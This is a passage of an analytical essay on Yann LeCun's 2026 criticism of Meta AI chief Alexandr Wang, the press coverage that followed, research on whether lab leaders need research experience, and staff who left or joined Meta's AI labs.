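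LeCun told Heikkilä that he felt pressure to keep such opinions to himself. He was "sure there's a lot of people at Meta, including perhaps Alex", who would prefer him not to tell the world that LLMs were a dead end. He said he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong", and that his "integrity as a scientist" would not let him stay quiet. With "perhaps", he was guessing at what Wang wanted, and he did not report any order to be silent. He had criticised LLMs in public for years while working at Meta, though his colleagues may well have been tired of hearing it. At Davos he said that his view had made him unpopular at Meta, and that the company's exclusive focus on LLMs, with tens of billions of dollars going into data centres, had contributed to his decision to leave.

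LeCun also had a financial interest in the argument. At the time of the interview, AMI Labs was seeking a $3 billion valuation, and its appeal to investors depended on the idea that LLMs would not be enough. But he held this view long before he had a company to promote, so the money probably doesn't explain it. He expected early "baby" versions of the new systems within a year and full-scale ones a few years later, but admitted there might be "an obstacle we're not seeing yet". He left the job of chief executive to Alex LeBrun and became executive chairman, calling himself "too disorganized for this, and also too old".

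Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) treated the disagreement over LLMs as the real source of the outburst. It argued that the disagreement hardly mattered to Meta, because every large technology company now needed good LLMs, whether or not they led to superintelligence. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that Meta had chosen the wrong technology, but not to the complaint about Wang's experience, which someone who believed in LLMs could also make. But LeCun would also have disagreed about LLMs with Zhao, who had plenty of research experience.

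## How the press, Wang and LeCun followed up the remarks

LeCun made separate remarks about Wang's lack of research experience and about departures after Llama 4. Within four days, some news outlets had merged them into a warning that Wang would drive people out of Meta.

### From departures to an "exodus"

On 2 January, the day the interview appeared, Business Insider ran the headline "Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced' and predicts more Meta AI employee departures". The headline was accurate, but it did not mention the GenAI organisation, whose members LeCun had been discussing, so a reader could easily think he expected employees to leave because of Wang's inexperience.

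On 5 January the magazine Entrepreneur made that connection explicit. In the subheading of Small's article, LeCun warns that Wang "will trigger staff exodus". This changed the cause of his prediction and exaggerated its scale, since "a lot of people" can leave a division of several thousand while most of its staff stay. The article itself quoted the remark about the GenAI organisation, so its readers could see the difference.

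CNBC's *AI godfather says Meta’s new 29-year-old AI boss is ‘inexperienced’* (2026) appeared a day later, and its headline continued "and warns of staff exodus". CNBC didn't specify the cause but kept the stronger word "exodus", which doesn't appear in LeCun's quoted remarks. Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'* kept to his wording, except that its headline applied the prediction to people who hadn't yet left "Meta", which widened the prediction from one sidelined group to the whole company.

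The same outlets sometimes softened LeCun's criticism of Wang. Benzinga wrote that Wang "does not yet grasp" what attracts or alienates top researchers, and Ngo wrote that he did not yet have "sufficient practical research experience". LeCun had said that Wang had "no experience with research". The journalists added the "yet", which is a reasonable guess at LeCun's meaning, since he also said that Wang learns fast.

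Inc.'s *Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026) said LeCun left "abruptly" in November. He announced his departure that month but stayed until the end of the year, and had reportedly been considering leaving since September. "Scorched earth" fairly describes what he said about Llama 4 and Meta's faith in language models, but it fits his remarks about Wang less well because those included praise.

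The oddest version came from Rallies, a website for investors whose news summaries appear to be machine-written. According to Rallies' *Meta’s 29-Year-Old AI Chief Faces Criticism, LeCun Warns of Potential Talent Exodus*, LeCun was at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 22 May 2024 when he questioned Wang's appointment. Wang joined Meta more than a year later. CNBC had illustrated its article with a photograph of LeCun at VivaTech on that date, and in at least one republished copy the caption runs straight into the first sentence of the story. The software probably mistook the date and place in the caption for those of the remarks.

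A second summary, Rallies' *LeCun Flags AI Talent Exodus After Criticizing 29-Year-Old Meta AI Chief*, repeated the mistake about VivaTech. It added that LeCun expected "dozens of senior engineers and Ph.D. researchers" to leave within a year unless Meta changed direction. This estimate is almost certainly invented, since the newspaper and magazine reports of the interview contain nothing like it. LeCun's real prediction included no number or deadline, so anyone relying on this summary would judge him by the wrong forecast.

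### Support and disagreement

The trade publication eWEEK sided with LeCun. Its article *AI Godfather Slams Meta’s $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026) suggested that hiring Wang might become "the most expensive hiring mistake in tech history", though the text put the bet at $14 billion, not the $300 million in the headline. As evidence, it cited departures from the previous summer, including that of Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta before Wang.

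eWEEK also wrote that Meta retained only 64% of its AI employees, against 78% at Google DeepMind. It gave no source for these figures and did not say what period they covered. A retention rate is hard to interpret without the period, because any employer keeps fewer of its people over three years than over one. Wang's division was only six months old at the time, so a rate measured over a year or more would mostly describe Meta before he arrived.

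The article's best argument had little to do with Wang. It quoted Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had said months earlier, "My best case at Meta is we make money." At Anthropic, he said, the best case was to affect the future of humanity. Mann was competing with Meta for staff, and plenty of researchers took Meta's offers. But someone who shares his view would probably leave Meta even if its chief AI officer had a long research career.

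On 7 January, Semafor objected that Meta needed good LLMs whether or not they led to superintelligence, but this was not a defence of Wang's qualifications. Semafor accepted LeCun's doubts about simply making the models bigger, which it called "more or less consensus at this point". It considered the word "superintelligence" in the name of Wang's division "really just marketing".

In a concession to LeCun, Semafor also said the AI boom might slow breakthroughs compared with the previous decade, when companies gave brilliant academics immense resources and let them publish immediately. That closely describes FAIR in its early years. So Semafor's position was that Meta had to compete in LLMs even if science suffered.

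LeCun wouldn't accept that trade-off. He had told the Financial Times that Llama 4 fell behind because the product teams passed over FAIR's new ideas. If he was right, a company that neglects open-ended research will eventually make worse products, including LLMs. Semafor's answer works only if Meta could catch up using known methods, at least for a while. That was a reasonable assumption in January 2026, when several rivals had shown what worked.

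### Wang's reply

Wang gave his side on 13 May 2026 on Core Memory, a podcast hosted by the technology journalist Ashlee Vance. *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) was advertised as the first time he had spoken about the events of the past year and about Muse Spark, the model Meta had released in April. The description says he had "basically been in hiding" since joining Meta, which is an exaggeration because he had given a speech in New Delhi in February.

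Wang said he had seen LeCun in India a few weeks after the remarks. He also said that LeCun had congratulated Meta Superintelligence Labs on the launch of Muse Spark, according to Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill*. If Wang's "few weeks" is about right, the congratulations must have come after the meeting, because Meta released the model three months after the interview.

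Wang and LeCun probably met at the AI Impact Summit. The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit* (2026) dates Wang's speech there to 19 February, nearly seven weeks after the Financial Times published the interview. A photograph in Nusca (2026), *Meta takes the wraps off Muse Spark*, also shows him in New Delhi that day. In the speech he argued for open-source AI, a cause LeCun had championed at Meta. Wang's account of the meeting, as Business Insider relays it, doesn't include what they discussed.

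Wang told Vance that LeCun was "a notable, very outspoken person" and added, "I think everyone always knows what Yann is thinking." A copy of the article on the blog Techflie attributes these words to LeCun, evidently by mistake, since they refer to him in the third person. Wang called the hostilities among AI leaders "unfortunate" and said he hoped they would subside. When Vance suggested that relations in the field were getting worse, Wang replied, "Maybe it gets worse, then it gets better."

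LeCun did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, so Wang is the only source for the meeting and the congratulations. His account is probably reliable. LeCun readily corrects people in public, as he did over his role in the Llama models, so Wang would have been foolish to invent a friendly message from him.

But the congratulations aren't a retraction. LeCun thinks LLMs are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so he could praise a new one without changing his mind. He could also admire what the team had built and still think its leader lacked research experience. And people often congratulate former colleagues out of courtesy.

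In the remarks Business Insider reported, Wang did not dispute that he lacked research experience. He complained more generally of "various mischaracterizations" of AI leaders and said of his frustration, "I choose to just channel it into the work". This was sensibly diplomatic, since arguing about his qualifications with a Turing Award winner would have drawn more attention to them, and he could now point to a model instead.

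Wang could also have pointed to the people around him. Core Memory's description of the episode lists Nat Friedman, Shengjia Zhao and the investor Daniel Gross among the "all-stars" in Meta's AI hierarchy, and says Zuckerberg had delivered soup to people he was trying to recruit. Even if Wang didn't know what attracts researchers, his chief scientist presumably did, and Zuckerberg was prepared to do much of the recruiting himself.

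In the same interview, Vance said he had texted Sam Altman, Wang's former roommate, about it, and that Altman "did not have flattering things to say". Wang did not comment directly on his relationship with Altman. In June 2025 Altman had criticised Meta's enormous pay offers, saying, "I don't think that's going to set up a great culture." This is close to LeCun's point about what attracts researchers, because people who join mainly for money may leave when someone offers more. But Altman was trying to keep his own staff at the time.

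### LeCun's later interviews

Two days after Wang's podcast appearance, LeCun gave a long interview to Jacob Effron, an investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint. Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) lists about two and a half minutes on why he left Meta, followed by nearly twelve on FAIR. The episode summary does not mention Wang. It emphasises that LeCun had "zero technical influence on Llama" and that research and products place conflicting demands on large laboratories.

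These were also his main themes at VivaTech in June, where he said he had left because of the changes at FAIR. Dina reports that in July he again explained, at the RAISE summit, why he had left to build world models. By then he was describing his departure mostly as a disagreement about science and the freedom to pursue it. This fits what he wrote in his farewell in November 2025, before he was asked about Wang's age.

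He had given no date for the departures he predicted from Meta, but he also told Effron that he expected the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needed a different approach from LLMs. Little about the industry's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it will do so by then.

LeCun was harder on Elon Musk than he had been on Wang. In June he told CNBC that Musk's company xAI was "kind of a failure" and couldn't compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. He said this was because its founding team "has left, or was fired" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He thought Musk now found it "very, very difficult" to hire the best people because of how he had treated the previous team.

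This helps explain the remark about what researchers find "attractive or repulsive". LeCun seems to judge a laboratory largely by whether good researchers want to work there, and he applied this standard to a company he had never worked for. That makes it less likely that he invented the standard to get back at Wang. The two cases differ, though, in that he criticised Musk for things he believed Musk had done and Wang for a lack of experience.

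### What each man had to gain

Constantin's headline about LeCun reads "He’s also selling the alternative." LeCun was raising $1 billion for AMI Labs and had sought a valuation of $3 billion around the time of the Financial Times interview. Even if that valuation included the new money, investors would have been paying about $2 billion for his reputation, his team and an idea that might take years to work. In June he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices, which would give investors a good reason to put their money elsewhere.

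LeCun was also a possible employer of the people he expected to leave. AMI Labs is based in Paris, where FAIR researchers had built the first Llama model, and it works on ideas that he developed with colleagues at Meta. A researcher who was unsure about staying might well have read his prediction as encouragement to go. LeCun could help make the prediction come true by hiring some of those people, although moves from FAIR to AMI Labs would be little evidence about the GenAI organisation.

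In November LeCun had said that Meta would be a partner of AMI Labs, which gave him a reason not to insult Meta's chief AI officer. But he told Effron that AMI Labs had taken no money from Silicon Valley's venture capital firms, so he had less need than most founders to stay on good terms with people there.

Some of LeCun's claims call for more caution than others, but his statement that Wang had no research experience calls for almost none, because anyone can check it against Wang's career. Some of Meta's staff had also reportedly doubted Wang's credentials in December, before the interview. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees and with associates of Wang, reported in June that he was still facing criticism over his experience but had begun to get results.

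LeCun's opinion of LLMs warrants moderate skepticism. He held it before he founded his company, but having asked investors for $1 billion based on it, he will find it hard to give up. His prediction about departures warrants the most skepticism, because he stood to gain if people believed it, gave no figures, and was in a position to hire some of those who left.

Wang had at least as much at stake. Zuckerberg told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in an October podcast interview (Cheeky Pint, *Muse Wonder*, 2026) that at the end of 2025 he was preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion to AI. "We haven’t seen the models yet," he said of that time, and he recalled asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman. LeCun was publicly questioning Wang's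 experience within weeks of Zuckerberg staking that money on Wang's judgement.

Wang also needed to keep recruiting. A story in which his best-known critic meets him in India and later congratulates his team would reassure a researcher considering an offer from Meta. Wang told it while promoting Muse Spark, and he had reason to leave out anything less friendly that LeCun might have said.

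## Does the head of a research laboratory need research experience?

LeCun's remarks about Wang amount to an argument that Wang has never practised research, that people without research experience tend to misjudge what researchers want, and that a leader who misjudges this will lose their researchers. LeCun only implied the last step, since the departures he predicted had to do with Llama 4. The argument would apply to anyone in Wang's position, and economists have studied parts of it for years.

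### Wang's research record

In October 2026 the Financial Times wrote that Wang had never worked on training a model, presumably meaning before he joined Meta. Scale probably came closest to building one with Defense Llama, a military model based on Meta's Llama 3. According to Goldman, Scale worked on it with Meta and the US Department of Defense. Adapting a finished model takes much less research than designing and training a new one. Wang was also running a company of about 1,500 people, so he is unlikely to have done much of the work himself.

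Wang did know the data side of AI well. In 2024 he told Fortune that further progress would require computing power, better algorithms and data, and that Scale's contribution was the data. He also knew people in the field. MoneyWeek's *Alexandr Wang* quotes Dan Levine of Accel, an early investor in Scale, as saying that very few companies besides Scale and the chip-maker Nvidia had "deep relationships with every top AI research team". Levine had a financial interest in Scale, but its customer list supports his claim.

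By the autumn of 2026, Wang had also spent sixteen months running a laboratory. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, which Huxiu published in Chinese, he described how Meta prepared a model for its personal assistant, Muse. The team listed more than 100 things the assistant should be able to do, built a test for each and worked out how to train the model to pass. Many versions passed about 80 tests and failed about 20, and the team held the product back until one passed them all. This is close to the testing that Scale did for its customers, so Wang's earlier experience was more relevant than LeCun acknowledged. LeCun's description of Wang was accurate in January 2026, but it is gradually becoming less accurate as Wang gains experience.

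### What researchers want

LeCun thinks researchers want to choose their own problems and publish the results. Salaries are a poor guide to how much they value this, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom. In a 2004 article in *Management Science*, Scott Stern therefore compared the different job offers that each biologist in his study had received when finishing a postdoctoral post. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work tended to offer them less money, which suggests that scientists will give up some pay for that freedom.

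The extra pay that scientists want for giving up publishing varies widely around the average. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that did or didn't allow publishing. Some would have given it up for no extra pay. Those who cared most about money required less than others, as did those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job. Abler and better-trained scientists required more. A laboratory built on "talent density" may therefore have to pay more to stop its researchers publishing, although Meta could afford almost any premium they might ask for. The survey asked life scientists about possible jobs, and AI researchers may well be different.

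So LeCun could be right about FAIR but wrong about TBD Lab. FAIR had attracted people who wanted to publish. Many of Wang's recruits came from companies that kept much of their work secret, and they had accepted enormous sums to build language models. When LeCun says "a researcher like me," he is describing a rather unusual researcher. A researcher knows from experience what people like him want, but he may misjudge people who chose a different kind of career.

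Freedom seems to help with some kinds of research. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) cites a comparison by Azoulay, Zivin and Manso of two American funders of medical science. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its researchers a lot of autonomy and tolerates early failure, while the National Institutes of Health reviews its researchers sooner and expects results defined in advance. The Howard Hughes researchers produced more novel and more highly cited papers.

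Wang told Senra something similar. He compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value, and contrasted it with building a skyscraper, where steady work brings steady progress. He said he had been a hands-on manager at Scale but now acted more like a coach, mainly creating the conditions for talented people to do their best work. LeCun could hardly object to any of this, but it is weak evidence of what Wang understood when he arrived, because he was describing himself after more than a year among researchers.

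Wang's handling of credit is less reassuring. Meta built Muse Spark, the first major model from TBD Lab, partly with code and data associated with Llama 4, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, published in June 2026. Wang's suggestion that his team had developed it "from scratch" irritated people who felt he was ignoring the Llama team's contribution. Scientists' careers depend on credit, so someone who had written papers might have been more careful to acknowledge earlier work. But executives with doctorates also exaggerate when they promote a product.

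None of these studies tested whether managers with research experience are better at guessing what researchers want than managers without it. Experience plausibly helps, but a manager without it could make up for much of the difference by listening well.

### Studies of leaders and bosses

The economist Amanda Goodall has done the most direct work on whether researchers make better leaders of researchers. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, Goodall (2009) followed 55 British universities and 157 of their vice-chancellors, or heads. She counted how often other scholars had cited each vice-chancellor's work and adjusted the count for field, since a leading molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She then counted the departments at each university that received top grades in the national research assessments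 of 1992, 1996 and 2001.

Universities with more highly cited heads in the early 1990s improved more by 2001. Each extra point on Goodall's citation scale went with a gain of about 0.24 top-rated departments over the nine years. The ten universities that improved most had started with heads who averaged 9.6 points, against 3.1 at the ten that improved least. At that rate, the 6.5-point difference corresponds to between one and two extra top departments per university. If there were really no relationship, one this strong would appear by chance only about once in 500 times. But Goodall found no statistically significant effect on improvement between 1996 and 2001. She suggests that a head may need longer than five years to change a university, but this explanation isn't entirely convincing because there was an effect over the four years from 1992 to 1996.

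Goodall and colleagues later studied 169 heads of 58 economics departments in the United States between 1995 and 2010, measuring each department's share of the articles in 11 leading journals. An increase of one standard deviation in the head's citations, starting from zero, was associated with a later increase of about half a standard deviation in the department's share. The number of papers the head had written made no detectable difference once they took citations into account.

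Each additional citation added less benefit than the last, and on the fitted curve the total benefit reached its maximum at about 9,100 citations. By my calculation, a head with about 2,900 citations, which was one standard deviation, would already have just over half of that maximum.

This suggests that a research leader benefits from a solid research record but doesn't need a Turing Award. However, Goodall and colleagues only compared more successful researchers with less successful ones. Every head in their study had a doctorate, so nobody in the sample resembled Wang.

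Both studies are also limited because universities don't choose their leaders at random. An ambitious university might hire a famous scholar and, in the same years, build new laboratories and recruit better professors. Its research would then improve even if the new head did nothing. Measuring the leader first and the results later rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which good results attract a famous head, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Goodall checked that the universities that improved most weren't just those with the most room to improve. Her data covered too few years to test whether performance changed when the leader did. In the later study, she and her colleagues urge "extreme caution" about cause and effect.

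Evidence about ordinary bosses points the same way. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, used surveys of about 6,000 young American workers and 1,600 British ones. The British survey asked whether a worker's supervisor could do the worker's job if necessary. They conclude that a boss's technical competence predicts job satisfaction better than anything else they measured. In the American data, though, having a boss who had risen through the ranks or had started or owned the company raised satisfaction by only 0.047 points on a four-point scale. That is about a fifteenth of a standard deviation. (Wang would have counted as an expert boss on this measure at Scale, which he co-founded, but not at Meta.)

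Happy workers may also rate their bosses as more competent, which would create a correlation even if competence had no effect on satisfaction. Artz and colleagues partly address this by following the same people over time. When a worker stayed in the same job and the supervisor's competence rose, the worker's satisfaction tended to rise too. This method removes the effect of a permanently cheerful temperament, but not of a temporary good mood that raises both ratings.

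The link between dissatisfaction and departures is better established. Job satisfaction predicts who will quit, and Artz and colleagues found a similar pattern in workers' wish to leave. Their later article, *How Common Are Bad Bosses?*, cites a Gallup survey in which half of American employees said they had left a company because of a bad boss. But a boss can be bad in many ways unrelated to technical knowledge, and people who have left a job may prefer to blame the boss.

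### Universities and Meta

FAIR was quite similar to the universities that Goodall studied. TBD Lab is different because its members work together on a few very expensive models, and much of what they learn stays secret. A university also has years to benefit from a good leader, whereas Meta released Muse Spark ten months after Wang arrived.

These differences don't all favour Wang. A vice-chancellor who misjudges one department still has dozens of others, but a laboratory that commits most of its computing power to one poorly designed model may lose months. The leader's own scientific judgement could therefore matter more at Meta than at a university, though less so if the leader can reliably get good judgement from someone else.

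It is also unclear which university post corresponds to Wang's. As head of a division of several thousand people, he resembles a vice-chancellor, with two researchers, Shengjia Zhao and FAIR's director, Rob Fergus, as his heads of department. But Wang told Senra that more than 200 researchers report directly to him, which makes him their immediate boss as well. Meeting each of them for an hour would take him at least five full working weeks. He can't be supervising their experiments in any detail, so they must get most of their scientific guidance from Zhao and from each other.

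### What Wang does and what Zhao does

Meta had good reasons to divide the work this way. Zuckerberg wanted someone to recruit researchers and rebuild the organisation quickly, and a distinguished scientist might have been worse at both. Zhao could supply the scientific knowledge. According to Wagner, OpenAI had listed him as one of more than 20 "foundational researchers" on its reasoning model o1. If a laboratory needs both a manager and a scientist, they don't obviously have to be the same person.

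Some of the research on universities supports this. Goodall and colleagues describe a study by McCormack, Propper and Smith, who interviewed 248 heads of department at 112 British universities. Better-managed departments did better at both research and teaching at every type of university. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whom they also cite, followed 255 departments of evolutionary biology over twenty years. When a star researcher arrived, other good scientists followed, which raised the department's later output more than any other effect of the arrival. A manager who isn't a star researcher might therefore start the same process by recruiting a few.

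The vice-chancellors Goodall interviewed described their work in similar terms. One spoke of attracting the best people, "offering good facilities and creating the right environment". Others said they spent much of their time on appointments. Wang does much the same work, though he has far more money to do it with.

But when Goodall asked 26 university heads in Britain and the United States why scholars might lead better, many said that a researcher had more credibility with other researchers. They also thought that a scholar understood the work, set a higher standard and showed by being appointed that the university valued research. Wang can borrow the understanding from Zhao, and Zhao's presence may reassure recruits. Credibility is harder to borrow, since the person who approves a researcher's computing power and pay is still Wang. (These heads were presumably scholars for the most part,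 so it would be surprising if they had thought scholarship useless.)

Allocating computing power is also partly a scientific decision. Suppose two groups each want most of the available chips for a month, one to test a new model design and the other to train the existing design on better data. Wang can ask Zhao which experiment is more promising. But if Zhao and another senior researcher disagree, Wang has to decide whose judgement to trust, which is difficult for someone who can't assess their reasons.

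Wang hasn't left all of the science to Zhao. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Wang had concentrated "from the beginning" on making the models good with images and video as well as text, because people use Meta's products for those things. The Financial Times reports that Wang drew up the laboratory's research plan by combining his and Zuckerberg's aims with individual researchers' convictions and the practical limits of the computing infrastructure. An executive can reasonably choose what a model should be good at, but how to make it good is a research question. Zhao reports to Wang, so Wang formally has the final word when the two decisions overlap, but there is little public information about who has it in practice.

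Wang's willingness to take advice therefore matters a great deal. Russ Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the Financial Times that "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen." LeCun had also said, in almost the same words, that Wang knows what he doesn't know. Two senior researchers who had worked at Meta, one of them a critic, thus agree that Wang has the quality an inexperienced head most needs. Others inside the company called his leadership frenetic and doubted that Meta could reach the front of the field under him. They seem to object more to his style and results than to any scientific mistakes.

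### The heads of rival laboratories

Wang's rivals differ in how much research experience they have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. Sam Altman dropped out of university and was an entrepreneur and investor before he ran OpenAI. Elon Musk had no record in AI research when he founded xAI.

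OpenAI is the best example for Wang's defenders. It produced ChatGPT under Altman, who is not a researcher but has had one as chief scientist, first Ilya Sutskever and later Jakub Pachocki. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares, so loyalty may not have been their only motive, but their threat still makes it hard to argue that researchers won't follow a leader from outside research. LeCun could answer with xAI, whose founding team he said had left or been fired.

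Altman and Musk run whole companies, so their position is closer to Zuckerberg's than to Wang's. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman are better matches for Wang. Hassabis runs the AI laboratory of a much larger company. Microsoft hired Suleyman from the start-up Inflection in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, through a deal that Goldman compares to Meta's with Scale. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis but was not a scientist. There are too few laboratories, and they differ too much in money, computing power and age, for anyone to isolate the effect of the leader's background.

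FAIR's history is awkward for LeCun's argument. He and Joelle Pineau, another accomplished researcher, had directed it, yet it lost many of its people before Wang arrived. Meta's wider AI organisation also lost people, including Devi Parikh and two other leading researchers, who left in 2024 to found a start-up, Yutori. FAIR's leaders presumably knew what attracts researchers, but Zuckerberg decided how much money and computing power they could offer.

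## Who left Meta's AI laboratories in 2026, and who joined

Several well-known people left Meta in 2026, and they came from groups with different reasons to leave. The former GenAI staff, the subject of LeCun's prediction, had lost Zuckerberg's confidence. FAIR's researchers had lost colleagues and some of their freedom to publish. The recruits of 2025 had come from rival companies to build new models under Wang. Meta also laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May 2026, and most of those people had presumably never worked in an AI laboratory.

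### The Llama team and FAIR

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the former head of Meta's GenAI organisation, was among the first to leave. Airbnb named him its chief technology officer in January 2026, the month of LeCun's interview. His departure fits LeCun's prediction well, though he had presumably arranged it before the interview appeared.

The many people who worked under him are much harder to follow, because news outlets don't report, for example, that an engineer who prepared Llama's training data now works for a bank. Anyone testing LeCun's prediction could start with the names on the Llama papers, although some contributors belonged to other groups.

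Some of Meta's other researchers left for rivals. Pengchuan Zhang, a research scientist, announced on 24 February that he was joining OpenAI to work on world models and robotics, according to *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. OpenAI is best known for LLMs, but Zhang could work on world models there, so a researcher with LeCun's interests didn't necessarily have to leave the big laboratories.

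Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, hired several Meta veterans. Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build models, had become the start-up's chief technology officer after 11 years at Meta. Piotr Dollár also moved there, according to a summary on daily.dev. He co-wrote the paper on Segment Anything, a FAIR project to pick out any object in an image. Weiyao Wang followed in April 2026, after eight years at Meta working on models that interpret images and other kinds of data together.

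TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* reports that the start-up had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer, judging by their LinkedIn profiles. The article suggests that they were drawn by the potential value of its shares. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, and a company of that size can grow tenfold much more easily than Meta can. Meta's researchers already earned millions, but shares in the start-up could eventually be worth far more. For FAIR researchers who cared more about world models than money, LeCun's company was another obvious destination.

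### The recruits who left

The departures of the 2025 recruits attracted more attention, partly because Meta had paid so much for them. Ruoming Pang, who had led the team that built Apple's AI models, left in February 2026. At Meta Superintelligence Labs he oversaw infrastructure, the chips and software on which researchers train models. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* cites The Information's report that OpenAI had hired him.

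Pang had stayed for barely seven months, although his pay package was reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years (Business Today, 2026). If Meta had spread $200 million evenly over four years, he would have received about $29 million and forfeited about $171 million. OpenAI may have made up some of the difference. Even so, people don't give up that much money lightly, and he left two months before his division released its first major model.

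OpenAI's former head of computing also returned to the company from Meta, reportedly after about three months.

Jiahui Yu announced his departure on 14 August. Fortune reported at the time of his hiring that he had signed with Meta on 27 June 2025, the same day as Shengjia Zhao, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren, who also came from OpenAI. He had led perception research there. At Meta he helped Zuckerberg and Wang set up TBD Lab and worked on multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text.

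Yu wrote that he was leaving after about 14 months to found a company, because he had come to believe that something vital to humanity's future, which he didn't name, was getting very little attention. He called the experience inspiring and rewarding, and said he was proud of his team's work on Muse Spark, a voice mode, and models that generate images and video. Several colleagues publicly wished him well.

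智东西 concluded from departures like these that Zuckerberg's strategy of using huge pay packages to keep people was failing. That seems premature, because the article discusses only three people by name, and Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers for the new effort by August 2025. One of the three, Zhang, wasn't among the star recruits.

Andrew Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September that he was leaving Meta. He had worked there for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023, then co-founded Thinking Machines, and returned to Meta in October 2025 to work in TBD Lab. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), he had delayed leaving until the company launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models. Meta announced both on 8 September. Albergotti couldn't establish why he was leaving.

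News reports disagree about how much money Tulloch gave up. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) put his package at $1.5 billion over six years, which would mean he left less than a sixth of the way through the term. The Wall Street Journal had reported that he turned down that offer, which would have reached $1.5 billion only with the highest bonuses and an excellent share price. He joined some months later for an undisclosed amount, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). The Journal's version is more credible because it fits the gap between the summer offer and his arrival in October.

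Tulloch's delay also suggests that he had not fallen out badly with his boss, since someone who had would be less likely to stay until a product was ready. But he may have had a bonus that depended on the launch, or he may not have wanted to let his team down. Yu also left once his team had finished its main models. It is normal to leave between projects, and the end of a project is also when people's work is most visible to investors and other employers.

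### The cuts and transfers of May 2026

Meta made the May layoffs when its revenue and profit were at record highs. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that in the same period the company moved 20% to 30% of its software engineers to data labelling with almost no notice. Meta did not ask the engineers or their managers what they wanted. A team could learn that its two most experienced members would be working on AI training from Monday.

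Labelling data for a coding model takes more skill than drawing boxes around pedestrians. It involves writing realistic programming tasks, correct solutions, and tests that separate good answers from bad ones. Meta employed many people who could do this, and Gergely connects the transfers to the company's attempt to restart work on a coding model. The plan made sense for the laboratory, but from the engineers' point of view, Meta had replaced the job they had chosen with work that companies usually contract out.

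Many of them began looking for other jobs. Gergely spoke to seven senior engineers whom Meta had offered extra shares to stay after they resigned. The offers ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million, spread over three years. Long-serving engineers told him that Meta had never made such counter-offers before. Meta offered more than $1 million each in shares to three engineers who had offers from Anthropic. Two declined. The third accepted, then left for Anthropic a month later and forfeited the shares.

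One engineer whom Meta had moved to labelling was so keen to leave that they were ready to take a pay cut at Google. Meta offered them a large grant of shares. The engineer told Google, which raised its offer above Meta's. The engineer then left for more money than they had originally hoped for.

These stories come mostly from people who had decided to resign, so they don't show what share of engineers left. They also concern engineers across the company, few of whom would have worked in FAIR or TBD Lab, but the infrastructure specialists among them matter to the laboratories too. One of these specialists told Gergely about a "doom loop" in which low morale makes the organisation slow. This engineer turned down offers from Google and an AI start-up after getting a supportive new manager, but left when the start-up's founder offered more shares a month later.

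Emily Dalton Smith, who left in June, also worked outside the research laboratories. She took charge of converting Meta's internal tools to AI in April and left about two months later, according to Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026). Her job concerned how Meta's employees use AI, so her departure is weak evidence of whether researchers wanted to work for Wang.

### The people who joined

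Meta kept recruiting throughout this period. After Murati rejected its reported $1 billion offer for Thinking Machines, Meta hired her staff one at a time. The fifth founding member to move was Joshua Gross, in April 2026. He had built the start-up's main product, Tinker, and joined Meta Superintelligence Labs to lead engineering teams, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Meta has now poached five founding members from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). TechCrunch's article cites a Business Insider count of seven.

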